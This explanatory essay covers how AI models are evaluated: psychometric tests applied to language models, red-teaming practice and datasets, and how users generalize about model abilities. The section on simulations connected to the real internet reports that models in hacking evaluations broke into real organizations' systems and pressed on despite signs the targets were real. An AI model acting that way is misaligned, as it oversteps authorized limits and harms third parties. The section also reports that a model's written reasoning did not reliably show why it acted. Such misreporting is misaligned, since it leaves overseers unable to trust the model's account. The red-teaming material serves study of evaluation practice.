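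### How a questionnaire comes to measure a trait

Nobody can measure open-mindedness directly. Psychologists write statements, or *items*, that open-minded people should be more likely to agree with, give them to a large sample of people, and check which answers go together. One item in a widely used personality questionnaire is "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a simple version of the standard model, a person's answer *X* is

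*X* = *α* + *λ* × *θ* + *ε*,

where *α* is a constant, *θ* is how open-minded the person is, and *ε* covers everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misreading. The *loading* *λ* is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Researchers estimate loadings with *factor analysis* or similar methods, which reduce the correlations among many answers to a few underlying traits.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a loading of 0.60 for this item in a sample of 470 people. On standardized scales, squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, which here is 36 percent. One item is therefore a weak measure, but many of the errors cancel out across a dozen items.

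The score also has to be stable. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, reports that people's scores on this questionnaire correlate at 0.76 to 0.84 when they retake it after eight weeks. Unstable scores make real relationships harder to detect, because a test's reliability limits how strongly it can be expected to correlate with anything else. If the reliability is only 0.40, that limit is the square root of 0.40, about 0.63.

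Finally, the score has to reflect the trait the test is said to measure. How well a test measures that trait is called its *construct validity*. Much of the evidence for it comes from behavior. For instance, people who score high on a test of sexism tend to judge female job applicants more harshly. All this evidence is about a particular population, which for the personality questionnaire is English-speaking adults.

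### What has to be true of the model

An evaluator who gives a model a test designed for people and interprets the score in the usual way assumes that the model has the trait the test measures. Sühr and colleagues compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot had died. Lin points out that human anxiety involves a lasting self and a body that can be harmed, and nobody has established that models have anything similar.

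This assumption is easy to weaken. Ye and colleagues say that they do not credit models with experience, and that they use "trait" to mean only a systematic pattern in a model's responses. By that definition, a model is "anxious" if it reliably produces anxious-sounding text.

The weaker definition still requires a pattern, so the evaluator also assumes that answers to the items correlate in models as they do in people. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*, and they check it even when they use a test in a new country. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the personality questionnaire 100 times. The item about being inventive had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, the trait it is meant to measure, and 0.24 on neuroticism. A loading of 0.25 means that open-mindedness accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in answers to that item. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items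 because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks because the 470 people differed from one another in open-mindedness, whereas all 100 sets of answers came from one model. If GPT-4 had a fixed level of open-mindedness, its runs would differ only by noise and the loading would be near zero. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they add that the test also failed when researchers created variation in other ways, such as by telling the model to play different characters.

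Some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts, which is better evidence against the assumption. An average score can hide this. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every item, and half the items for a trait are reversed, so that agreement counts against the trait. The scorer turns each 4 on a reversed item into a 2, so the average is 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's scores would look normal for a person even though its answers didn't depend on what the items said.

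The last assumption is that the score predicts what the model will do. In a person, the same attitude presumably affects both how they answer a sexism questionnaire and whom they hire. But a company can train a model to reject sexist statements without changing how it writes about women. Anyone who believes that models do not think like people should want to see it demonstrated that a model's answers predict its behavior before relying on the score.

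### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) looked for the link in 17 models, from a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items, such as "Women are too easily offended"), the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (eight items about Black Americans) and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). Each model took each test five times, one item at a time.

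To check reliability, the researchers first reworded the items. Most models' answers changed no more than those of 144 Americans who took both versions. Then they reversed the order of the answer options, which makes little difference to people. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 percent of the sexism items, compared with the 17 percent expected from picking at random among the six options. The smallest Gemma model didn't give the same answer to any of the racism items, as would happen if it always chose the first option.

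Larger models were mostly more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed 38 percent of its answers on the morality questionnaire when the options were reversed. But it also changed 33 percent when the only difference was a question mark instead of a colon after "Your answer", so most of its inconsistency probably had little to do with the order of the options. None of the 17 models is a leading model now, and newer ones may be more consistent.

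The scores correlated much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47). Models that scored higher on valuing authority tended to score higher on "benevolent" sexism, which treats women as pure and in need of protection (0.43), and those that scored higher on valuing fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). With so few models, none of these correlations is statistically significant by the usual two-sided standard, though all three are in the predicted direction. They could also arise without the models having attitudes. For example, training a model to reject offensive statements would lower both its sexism and racism scores.

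For the comparison with behavior, Jung and colleagues gave the models realistic tasks. They dropped one model that did not follow the instructions well enough. To test moral values, they asked for advice on 227 dilemmas and had GPT-4o judge which values the advice favored. To test for racism, they posed as a white or a Black person moving to a large American city and asked which five of 20 neighborhoods to live in. To test for sexism, they requested reference letters for a woman called Kelly and a man called Joseph, and counted words that fit stereotypes of each sex.

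The test scores for moral values had negative or weakly positive correlations with the models' behavior. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that rejected the offensive statements more firmly tended to do worse on the tasks. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, but a request for a reference letter does not.

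The realistic tasks also have problems. Stereotyped letters score above 1, and all 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75. But the published list of stereotypically female words includes "him" and "her" and leaves out "his", so "her paintings" counts as stereotyped language and "his paintings" does not. This raises every model's score and could change their ranking. The models hardly differed on the moral dilemmas. Their advice favored fairness in 59 to 71 percent of the relevant cases, and the standard deviation between runs of a single model was as much as 8 points. No test could predict such small differences well. One of the purity dilemmas is about whether to confront a friend about their strong body odor, which has little to do with the questionnaire's items about chastity and God.

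The housing result is the most convincing. The smallest model recommended equally prosperous neighborhoods to Black and white people, while almost all the others clearly recommended more prosperous ones to white people. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap widened steadily with size, from 0.86 to 3.21 on an index of prosperity, and larger models tended to have lower racism scores. Size might explain both trends, and so the negative correlation between them, since a model with no information about Chicago's neighborhoods has no basis for recommending poorer ones to Black people. That would not make the test a reliable guide, because an evaluator who picked the model with the lowest racism score could still end up with one that steers Black people to poorer areas.

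### Is there a population of models?

Evaluators usually apply factor analysis to a sample that represents some population, but it is unclear what that population would be for language models. For this reason, Jung and colleagues, who treated each model as one individual, did not use factor analysis. Others treat repeated runs of one model as different people, or have the model play many characters. Lin warns that treating 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants makes results look far more precise than they are.

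Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines the same problem in benchmarks. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical ability, models' scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on history quizzes. Checking this requires a sample of models, but the ones available for study are an odd sample. Companies may release only those that did well in internal tests. The mix changes so fast that a pattern found one year may be gone the next. Models also differ in size, a design choice that affects nearly every score and has no human equivalent. Sühr and colleagues add that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard are modified versions of a few originals, which makes them more like members of a few very large families than a sample of unrelated people.

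Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from that leaderboard on 19 sets of reasoning problems. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation the problem sets had in common. An earlier study had found a similar factor and likened it to general intelligence in people. Kearns argues that the factor mostly reflects model size, and proposes an analysis in which size influences several separate abilities. In this analysis no single factor dominates, and the three largest account for 41, 36 and 14 percent.

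Kearns's new analysis adjusts for size and also assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. A version with the curve but without size gave nearly the same result (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the curve, rather than size, apparently broke up the dominant factor. Size does matter, but adjusting for it only lowers the average correlation between problem sets from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns held out each of the 19 problem sets in turn, the new analysis predicted scores better than a rival method on 12 of them, but the overall improvement could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.64).

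If the choice of curve can determine whether a factor analysis finds one general ability or three, evaluators should be cautious about concluding from such an analysis that models have "general intelligence" or any other trait.

### The case for human tests, and for replacing them

Human tests have the advantage of being short, and evaluators can put the same questions to people and models. They are also based on a theory. Someone writing a sexism benchmark from scratch might think only of hostility, but the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory also covers flattering sexism, the kind one might expect to find in a reference letter.

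Test scores have sometimes predicted what models write. Lin describes a study in which models played characters with assigned personalities. Their questionnaire scores matched the assignments and correlated, to varying degrees, with the personalities that human readers perceived in the models' stories. However, this may show only that a model told to be outgoing follows the instruction in both the questionnaire and the stories. Researchers got a stronger result by adapting the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from associations between words instead of asking about them. Their version used 5,000 neutral words, and its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. This supports borrowing ideas from human psychology, but the researchers had rebuilt the test to suit models.

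Sühr and colleagues want evaluators to stop using human tests and build new ones for AI. They propose finding out how models differ from one another and defining traits based on those differences. These traits might not include anxiety, and some might make no sense for people. Researchers could also run experiments that are impossible with human subjects, such as changing what a model learned in training and checking whether its score changes as predicted.

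Their objection extends to professional exams. They worry that reports of models passing the bar exam encourage misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a US judge penalized for citing cases that an AI had made up. They give no evidence that exam results had influenced these lawyers. Still, the example illustrates the problem well. An exam for people has little need to check whether candidates invent court cases, because hardly any do. (Ordinary users, too, may expect a model that gets a hard question right to get easier ones right.)

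The main difficulty with the proposal is that a test made for AI, like a human test, needs a population to calibrate it on. Sühr and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, it seems better to follow Jung and colleagues' more modest recommendation to keep the psychological theory but test models on tasks close to the ones they will do.

Evaluators can also rank models without claiming to measure a trait, and Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for this. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the systems' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed the same. The stable ranking seems to depend on the systems having learned from the same data, so it doesn't help much in comparing a model with a person.

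### When a human test assumes a human-like model

Suppose a company doesn't want its chatbot to agree that women are too easily offended. It can give the chatbot that statement a thousand times and count how often it agrees. The answers are the behavior the company cares about, so it needn't assume that the chatbot has any attitudes. The same is true if it repeats the test after each update to see whether the answers have changed.

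If the company instead concludes from a low score that the chatbot can screen job applicants fairly, it assumes that the chatbot's test answers are related to how it screens applicants. That relationship need not be human-like. The company could measure it in many models, as Jung and colleagues tried to do, and then use the score as an indicator without knowing why it works. But if the company trusts the score only because psychologists validated the test, it assumes that the chatbot resembles people in the way that matters for screening. An engineer there who says that models are nothing like people contradicts this assumption.

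An evaluator who compares a model with human averages, for example by calling it less neurotic than the typical adult, has to assume that the test items measure the same thing in models and people. For researchers who use models as substitutes for survey respondents, Lin instead asks for evidence that the models' answers match the spread of human answers and keep matching when the wording changes. The answers could match even if the process that produces them in a model is very different from the one in people. Only researchers who use a model to explain how people think need its internal workings to resemble human ones.

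Evaluators can easily slip from one of these claims to another. Ye and colleagues define traits as patterns of response, but then write that advanced models' high agreeableness and low neuroticism fit their design as helpful entities with "emotional stability and engaging personality". By their own definition, this can only mean that the models tend to produce calm and friendly text. Questionnaire answers cannot establish even that, because, as Lin notes, a model may score low on extraversion and then write highly extraverted replies to open-ended scenarios.

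## What red-teamers choose to test

Red-teamers try to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. They cannot test everything, so what they choose to test suggests where they think models are more likely to fail, or where failure would be worse. Red-teamers who send a model thousands of requests for criminal advice and none for medical advice seem to treat its medical advice as safe or unimportant, whatever they would say if asked.

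Red-teamers may choose a test partly because it is quick to run. A sensible tester multiplies the chance of a failure by its seriousness, divides by the hours needed to test for it, and looks where the result is highest. Someone who thinks long conversations are three times as likely as single prompts to produce a harmful answer, but take ten times as long to test, should still test single prompts. The choice therefore reveals the tester's view of the danger only if the alternatives take about the same time to test.

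### People who build and reuse attack datasets

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts or conversations meant to draw harmful answers from a model. They searched public repositories, ranked 107 suitable people by how often others had downloaded or cited their work, and invited 76. Of the 22 who took part, twelve had created a dataset and ten had reused one. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and focused on each person's published work to discourage idealized accounts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the study is weak evidence about teams inside AI companies.

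People who reused a dataset mostly adopted its definition of harm. Several started from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests from 2023, or BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. Others used an automatic classifier to pick out the harmful prompts, and so adopted the classifier's definition. Those who built their own datasets usually chose categories from published lists, using some of their own judgment. One team collected examples of social stigma, then kept those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Participants rarely challenged inherited definitions, though one removed 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with how they were labeled.

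Some red-teamers reused data because few datasets existed when they started, and others because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers. These reasons had little to do with what is dangerous. The red-teamers also knew the data had faults. One said that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails were rewordings of one another, and another said much the same of AdvBench.

The red-teamers found it hard to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A model may refuse and then answer anyway, or give made-up bomb-making instructions. One participant had run a competition that produced over two million chats, far too many for people to read. Most therefore relied on software, such as a list of forbidden words, a classifier or another language model. One used three automatic judges because he didn't trust any of them alone, and complained that a language model can score the same text differently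 each time. Only eight of the 22 had people check any results, although most thought human judgment more trustworthy.

### What these tests assume

Nineteen of the 22 red-teamers focused on single prompts rather than longer conversations. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which some models were 71 percent more vulnerable after five exchanges in English. One of the 19 said that a model may be hard to break at the first turn and much easier later, and mentioned his own team's paper on conversational attacks. Either his usual tests didn't match his stated view, or the count of 19 is slightly inaccurate.

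How much a tester has to assume depends on what they conclude. If one prompt gets a model to give dangerous instructions, the model has a fault, regardless of how people normally use it. But anyone who calls a model safe because it withstood a thousand single prompts assumes that longer conversations would go about as well. Most of the people in the study didn't need that assumption because they were trying to invent better attacks, but a company that later uses their dataset as a safety check does.

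The usual measure, the percentage of attacks that succeed, also assumes that the prompts are reasonably different. Suppose 80 of a dataset's 100 prompts reword the same request and the other 20 are all different. A model that fails only on the reworded request has one fault and a failure rate of 80 percent, while a model that fails on only the other 20 has 20 separate faults and a failure rate of 20 percent.

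Researchers who reuse AdvBench take its harmful requests and add their own method of attack. They assume only that the requests worth testing in 2023 are still worth testing, not that one model's failures carry over to the next. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) quotes a manager who made nearly the opposite assumption and told testers to avoid known attacks, because engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. That assumption seems riskier, since anyone can look up a documented attack and try it.

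Participants seldom had a particular user in mind. One had asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The model answered in English that it would inevitably ruin his eyesight, and in Chinese that he shouldn't worry. A tester who tries only English would have to assume that answers in other languages are about as safe.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that people's academic training shaped how they saw red-teaming. Twenty participants treated it as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, an approach the researchers associate with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The other two treated it as detecting known kinds of bad content, a standard task in NLP. But only four participants named machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field, while fourteen named language models or NLP. At least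 twelve of those fourteen must have taken the search view, so training can't be the main reason for the split.

### Fortresses and potions

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) contains an earlier, less formal version of the search view. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They recruited the people most active in sharing attacks online, including software engineers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, and asked them to demonstrate what they did.

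Participants most often described a model as a *fortress*, with walls to get around and guards to slip past. Others described it as an object they could push into a corner, or as a cake with morality "baked into" it. The phrases are the participants' own, and the researchers grouped them under headings such as "fortress". If a model is a fortress, harm comes from an attacker who gets in, so the obvious test is to try to break in. That picture leaves out people who are harmed without attacking anything. For example, one participant had described some ordinary problems to a counseling model, and it suggested suicide.

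Many also talked about magic and alchemy. They combined things without knowing why the results worked, and one thought that calling it magic helped people avoid believing their own hype about the models. The same person preferred to speak of a pile of powders and potions rather than a "toolbox", because people know what a tool does. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack and kept no systematic records. They didn't expect their successes to last. One had noticed that a well-known kind of attack from early 2022 no longer seemed to work on a newer company's model by the end of the year.

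Most of the red-teamers attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, and their choice of targets reflects this. One person got a model to explain how to raise the dead, which they presumably didn't consider a real danger. Another said he didn't care whether an AI says racist things, but thought it important to know whether its developers can stop it. For people like these, the subject of a test is weak evidence of what they fear. Their decision to attack the restrictions at all is better evidence, since it suggests they expected the restrictions to be weak. A professional red-teamer in the group couldn't remember his team ever failing to make a model misbehave.

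Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that researchers routinely ask models how to build a bomb, although the information is available on Wikipedia. Developers say their models should refuse, so an answer shows that the safeguards are brittle. Researchers can therefore use the question to test safeguards without finding the answer itself worrying.

### Budgets, bosses and tools

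Feffer and colleagues also provide evidence that resources decide much of what gets tested. They examined 104 research papers and six published red-teaming exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude. Crowdworkers, who had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, and may have left harder ones untested. Experts had more time, in two cases six or seven months, and explored other risks in more depth. This wasn't a controlled comparison, since the experts also knew more and had different concerns. Still, a crowdworker who tries insults for half an hour may have no view about whether the model would help with fraud.

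Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that nearly everyone agrees on, such as leaking private data. Feffer and colleagues think researchers put too much effort into the disputed kind. Researchers may test for offensive text more often because they consider it the greater danger, or because it is easier to produce and existing software can score it.

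Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China, including employees of technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers. Some had almost no choice about what to test. At a social media company, each member of a team monitored an assigned list of keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords. An expert testing a government chatbot received four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. These tests reflect the concerns of whoever compiled the lists. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out. This reasoning depends on how the company expects regulators to act, and the company could accept it even while thinking its model quite dangerous.

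Eleven participants said red-teaming began only after the software was built, when a serious finding would be expensive to act on. One contractor's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defending team should win. In another project, after the testers found a flaw that the defenders couldn't fix, managers ordered the testing to stop, although no one had judged the remaining untested behavior safe.

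Tools seem to have mattered less in these organizations than budgets and managers. Eleven of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for automated testing but didn't rely on the available tools, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The dataset researchers, by contrast, often relied on automatic judges to determine what counted as harm.

The tests red-teamers leave out are usually poor evidence of what they believe. Their choices between equally easy tests are more informative. A participant in a study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, picking prompts for a dataset, chose mostly requests for illegal advice and few about fake celebrity news. Both kinds would have been about equally easy to run, so his choice probably reflects a view about which is worse. He called illegal advice the "most important" but also the "most straightforward", so convenience was half of his stated reason.

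### Simulations connected to the real internet

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies discovered that tests of their models' hacking ability had reached real targets. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model had to break into a fictional network and find hidden information. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet, and models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and found a fourth case in August.

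Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as "unintentionally made available". Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for a similar incident, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model compromised an outside organization during testing with Irregular.

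The connection was open because of a configuration error that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about. Their false belief was about the network, so it isn't evidence of anyone's view of models.

Other parts of the design were deliberate. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, because the purpose was to measure what they could do. The prompts didn't limit where a model could look. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The company had also expanded its monitoring of AI agents used internally, but for evaluations it mostly just sampled the records afterwards.

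If everyone thought the network was closed, no one had a reason to forbid a model to leave it, so the missing limits are weak evidence of what the testers assumed. The lack of a second defense is stronger evidence. Anthropic says that a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and that the company needs to revise this thinking as models improve. The testers apparently assumed that the danger depends only on what is in the test environment, but it also depends on what the model can do if it gets out. Haste or cost may also have contributed.

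In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain the incident. The testers must have considered the access an acceptable risk, but Anthropic's account doesn't give their reasons.

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed within six weeks. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, and said the models had mistaken real systems for part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model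 mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had therefore assumed that a model's written reasoning shows why it acts, which is doubtful even for people, as Nisbett and Wilson showed in their study of shoppers.

Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and pursued the task recklessly. It had seen milder forms of both behaviors before, but its pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its limits. This is probably the clearest case here of people treating untested behavior as safe, although they may just not have thought of the test.

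The new rules for outside testers address both kinds of mistake. To guard against another configuration error, testers must check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. The other two rules reflect a changed view of how models behave. Testers must confirm that each exercise can be solved, because models tend to look elsewhere when it can't, and they must phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions.

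Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that its surroundings were at least partly fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these rates to the real world, which would mean assuming that a model that does harm in a simulation would do the same outside one.

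## Users who judge a model's abilities from a few answers

Ordinary users often decide what a model can do after one or two prompts, while professional testers can try thousands. A student who sees a chatbot get a physics question right may go on to trust it with mathematics, and one who sees it get a simple sum wrong may not trust it with anything.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the *human generalization function*, which they define as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered a different one. For example, a student's estimate of the chance that a model will answer a chemistry question correctly might rise by 15 points, from 60 to 75 percent, after she watches it answer a biology question.

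### Collecting and predicting 19,000 judgments

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each respondent was given 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, they estimated how likely a hypothetical, unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how the model had answered the other, and estimated again. The 16,347 questions came from two benchmarks covering 79 tasks, from law and college chemistry to keeping track of football players who swap positions.

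In a pilot with random pairs, most people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore collected the data in stages to find pairs that would change people's minds. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so, and mostly used those pairs in the next stage. This produced 18,480 judgments. For a final test they chose another 492 pairs, showed each to at least eight people and recorded the majority's response, which brought the total to 18,972. Because the researchers favored pairs that change minds, the data can't show how often users generalize in everyday life.

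They then compared methods of predicting whether a person would revise an estimate. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random pair of questions where the person revised the estimate above a random pair where they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. BERT did best, with 0.81. Llama-2 13B, a larger model trained on the same judgments, scored 0.79. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69, and GPT-4 scored 0.64.

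Vafa and colleagues suggest that larger models may have lost some of the information needed for this job. GPT-4's result is poor evidence for that, because GPT-4 saw only ten examples while BERT trained on more than 18,000. The 0.81 is also probably too high for ordinary pairs. The researchers picked the test pairs from those an earlier version of BERT had rated most or least likely to change minds, which left out the difficult cases in between.

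Still, people's revisions follow a pattern. According to BERT's predictions, people are more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent). In one example, a right answer to a basic question about color should leave people's confidence about a hard chemistry question unchanged, but a wrong answer should affect it. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since almost everyone who knows chemistry also knows colors, and so do plenty of adults who know no chemistry.

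### How a better model can cause more errors

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two models. Both can do arithmetic, and one can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The following example works the same way and uses invented numbers.

A bookkeeper has 300 questions: 100 sums, 100 about ordinary tax rules and 100 about obscure ones. She can give them to model A or model B. B correctly answers every question that A does, and some that A gets wrong. She tests each model on one sum and one question about an obscure rule. Both get the sum right, but only B gets the tax question right. She assumes that anyone who knows the obscure rules must know the ordinary ones.

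| | A: right out of 100 | A: her confidence | B: right out of 100 | B: her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 98 | 95% | 98 | 97% |
| Ordinary rules | 30 | 40% | 60 | 95% |
| Obscure rules | 10 | 15% | 95 | 92% |

Suppose a right answer saves her £1 and a wrong one costs her £9. Delegating a question is worthwhile only if she is more than 90 percent confident, because at 90 percent she expects one wrong answer to cancel the savings from nine right ones. She therefore gives A only the sums, gets two errors and gains £80 (98 − 2 × 9 = 80). She gives B everything, gets 2 + 40 + 5 = 47 errors and loses £170 (253 − 47 × 9 = −170).

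If a wrong answer cost her only £1, she would delegate whenever she was more than 50 percent confident. She would give each model the same questions as before, but would gain £96 with A and £206 with B. So the better model is worse for her only when mistakes are expensive. If she had known about B's weakness, she could have handled the ordinary rules herself and gained £130 even with expensive mistakes.

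### The test on real models

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers. Let *b* be a person's belief that the model will get a question right. A right answer adds *b* to the score and a wrong answer adds *α* × (1 − *b*), where *α* is the harm of a mistake relative to the value of a right answer. Dividing by the highest possible total puts the score between 0 and 1. A person should delegate when *b* is above *α* ÷ (1 + *α*), which is 90 percent when *α* is 9, as it was for the bookkeeper.

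| Confidence needed to delegate | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50 and 90 percent, and worst at 99 percent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The evidence for this is weaker than the bookkeeper's example might suggest. The beliefs came from BERT's simulation of people, not from people who had used these models. The gap between the best and worst models at 99 percent is only 0.013, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may explain some of it.

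At a 99 percent threshold, a mistake counts 99 times as much as a right answer, so the score is close to the average doubt, 1 − *b*, about questions the model gets wrong. The simulated users were a little over 60 percent confident that each model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong, and only a point or two more confident in GPT-4 than in Alpaca. Someone who needed 99 percent confidence wouldn't delegate anything at that level. The measurements therefore don't show GPT-4 making more errors than a weaker model on questions people chose to give it.

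Dividing by the highest possible total also means that a model gets little credit for making fewer mistakes. Suppose one model gets 250 of 1,000 questions wrong and another gets 500 wrong. If users are 63 percent confident in the first model on the questions it gets wrong, and 61 percent confident in the second on its own, the first gets the worse score at 99 percent, although it makes half as many mistakes. A stronger model is likely to score worse on this measure, because its additional right answers raise people's confidence in general, including on some questions it will get wrong. It avoids this only if it makes very few mistakes or makes them where people expect them.

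### Do people think models are like people?

The bookkeeper's inference makes sense if skills go together in models as they do in people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found more direct evidence that people assume this. They gave school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people got 67 percent, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. Other participants, paid for accuracy, then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people find hard. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

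However, participants' predictions for ChatGPT fell only about half as steeply with difficulty as their predictions for a person. They seem to have treated how hard a task is for humans as a rough guide to what ChatGPT could do, and may have realized that this guide was less reliable for ChatGPT than for people.

Some evidence suggests that people expect a machine's skills to be more uniform than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate how well another person or an AI had done on them. The researchers matched the AI's results to the other person's on each topic. Participants still expected the AI's scores on different topics to be more closely related than the person's, even when they saw the actual scores after each round. This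 expectation is closer to a belief that machines have one general intelligence than to treating the AI as a person.

A small side study by Vafa and colleagues also compared judgments of people and models. Respondents saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and predicted how the same source would do on another question. Their confidence predicted people's answers better than models'. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes this as people predicting humans well and language models poorly, which is a strong claim to base on a test covering two subjects. An advantage of the design is that respondents couldn't apply different theories to people and machines, so the same habits of judgment must have worked better for people.

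These studies recorded users' predictions, but not whether users believe that skills cluster in models as they do in people. Any conflict between the predictions and what the participants would say about models is therefore an inference. For example, someone who has heard that ChatGPT once failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" might well say that models have unexpected strengths and weaknesses, but still judge a model's abilities as they would the bookkeeper's.

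A few of Vafa and colleagues' respondents did explain their estimates. One wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question", which could be said equally well of a person. Another wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", which sounds more like a view about computers. A third reasoned that because the model had failed one question that could be looked up online, it would fail another. The researchers didn't analyze these comments, and there are too few to show what most respondents thought, but some respondents don't seem to have been thinking of the model as a person.

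Respondents also had a reason to generalize that doesn't depend on any theory of how models think. The survey didn't name the model, so they didn't know whether it was a good one. Kearns found, across thousands of models, that those that do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on others. A wrong answer to an easy question is therefore evidence that the model is weak, which should lower anyone's confidence in its ability to answer chemistry questions. A user who knows they are talking to a particular leading model has less reason to make this inference. Telling half the respondents the model's name would help separate the two explanations.

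### When the assumption affects what people do

In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people made 60 choices between giving a problem to a human and giving it to an AI, and saw each result. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

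This suggests that people generalize from humans to AI partly because of how the AI is presented. The mistake only slightly reduced the number of problems solved, though. With ten problems of each kind, the best policy results in 14.4 solved problems on average and giving everything to the AI results in 13.2, a difference that is easy to miss even after 60 trials.

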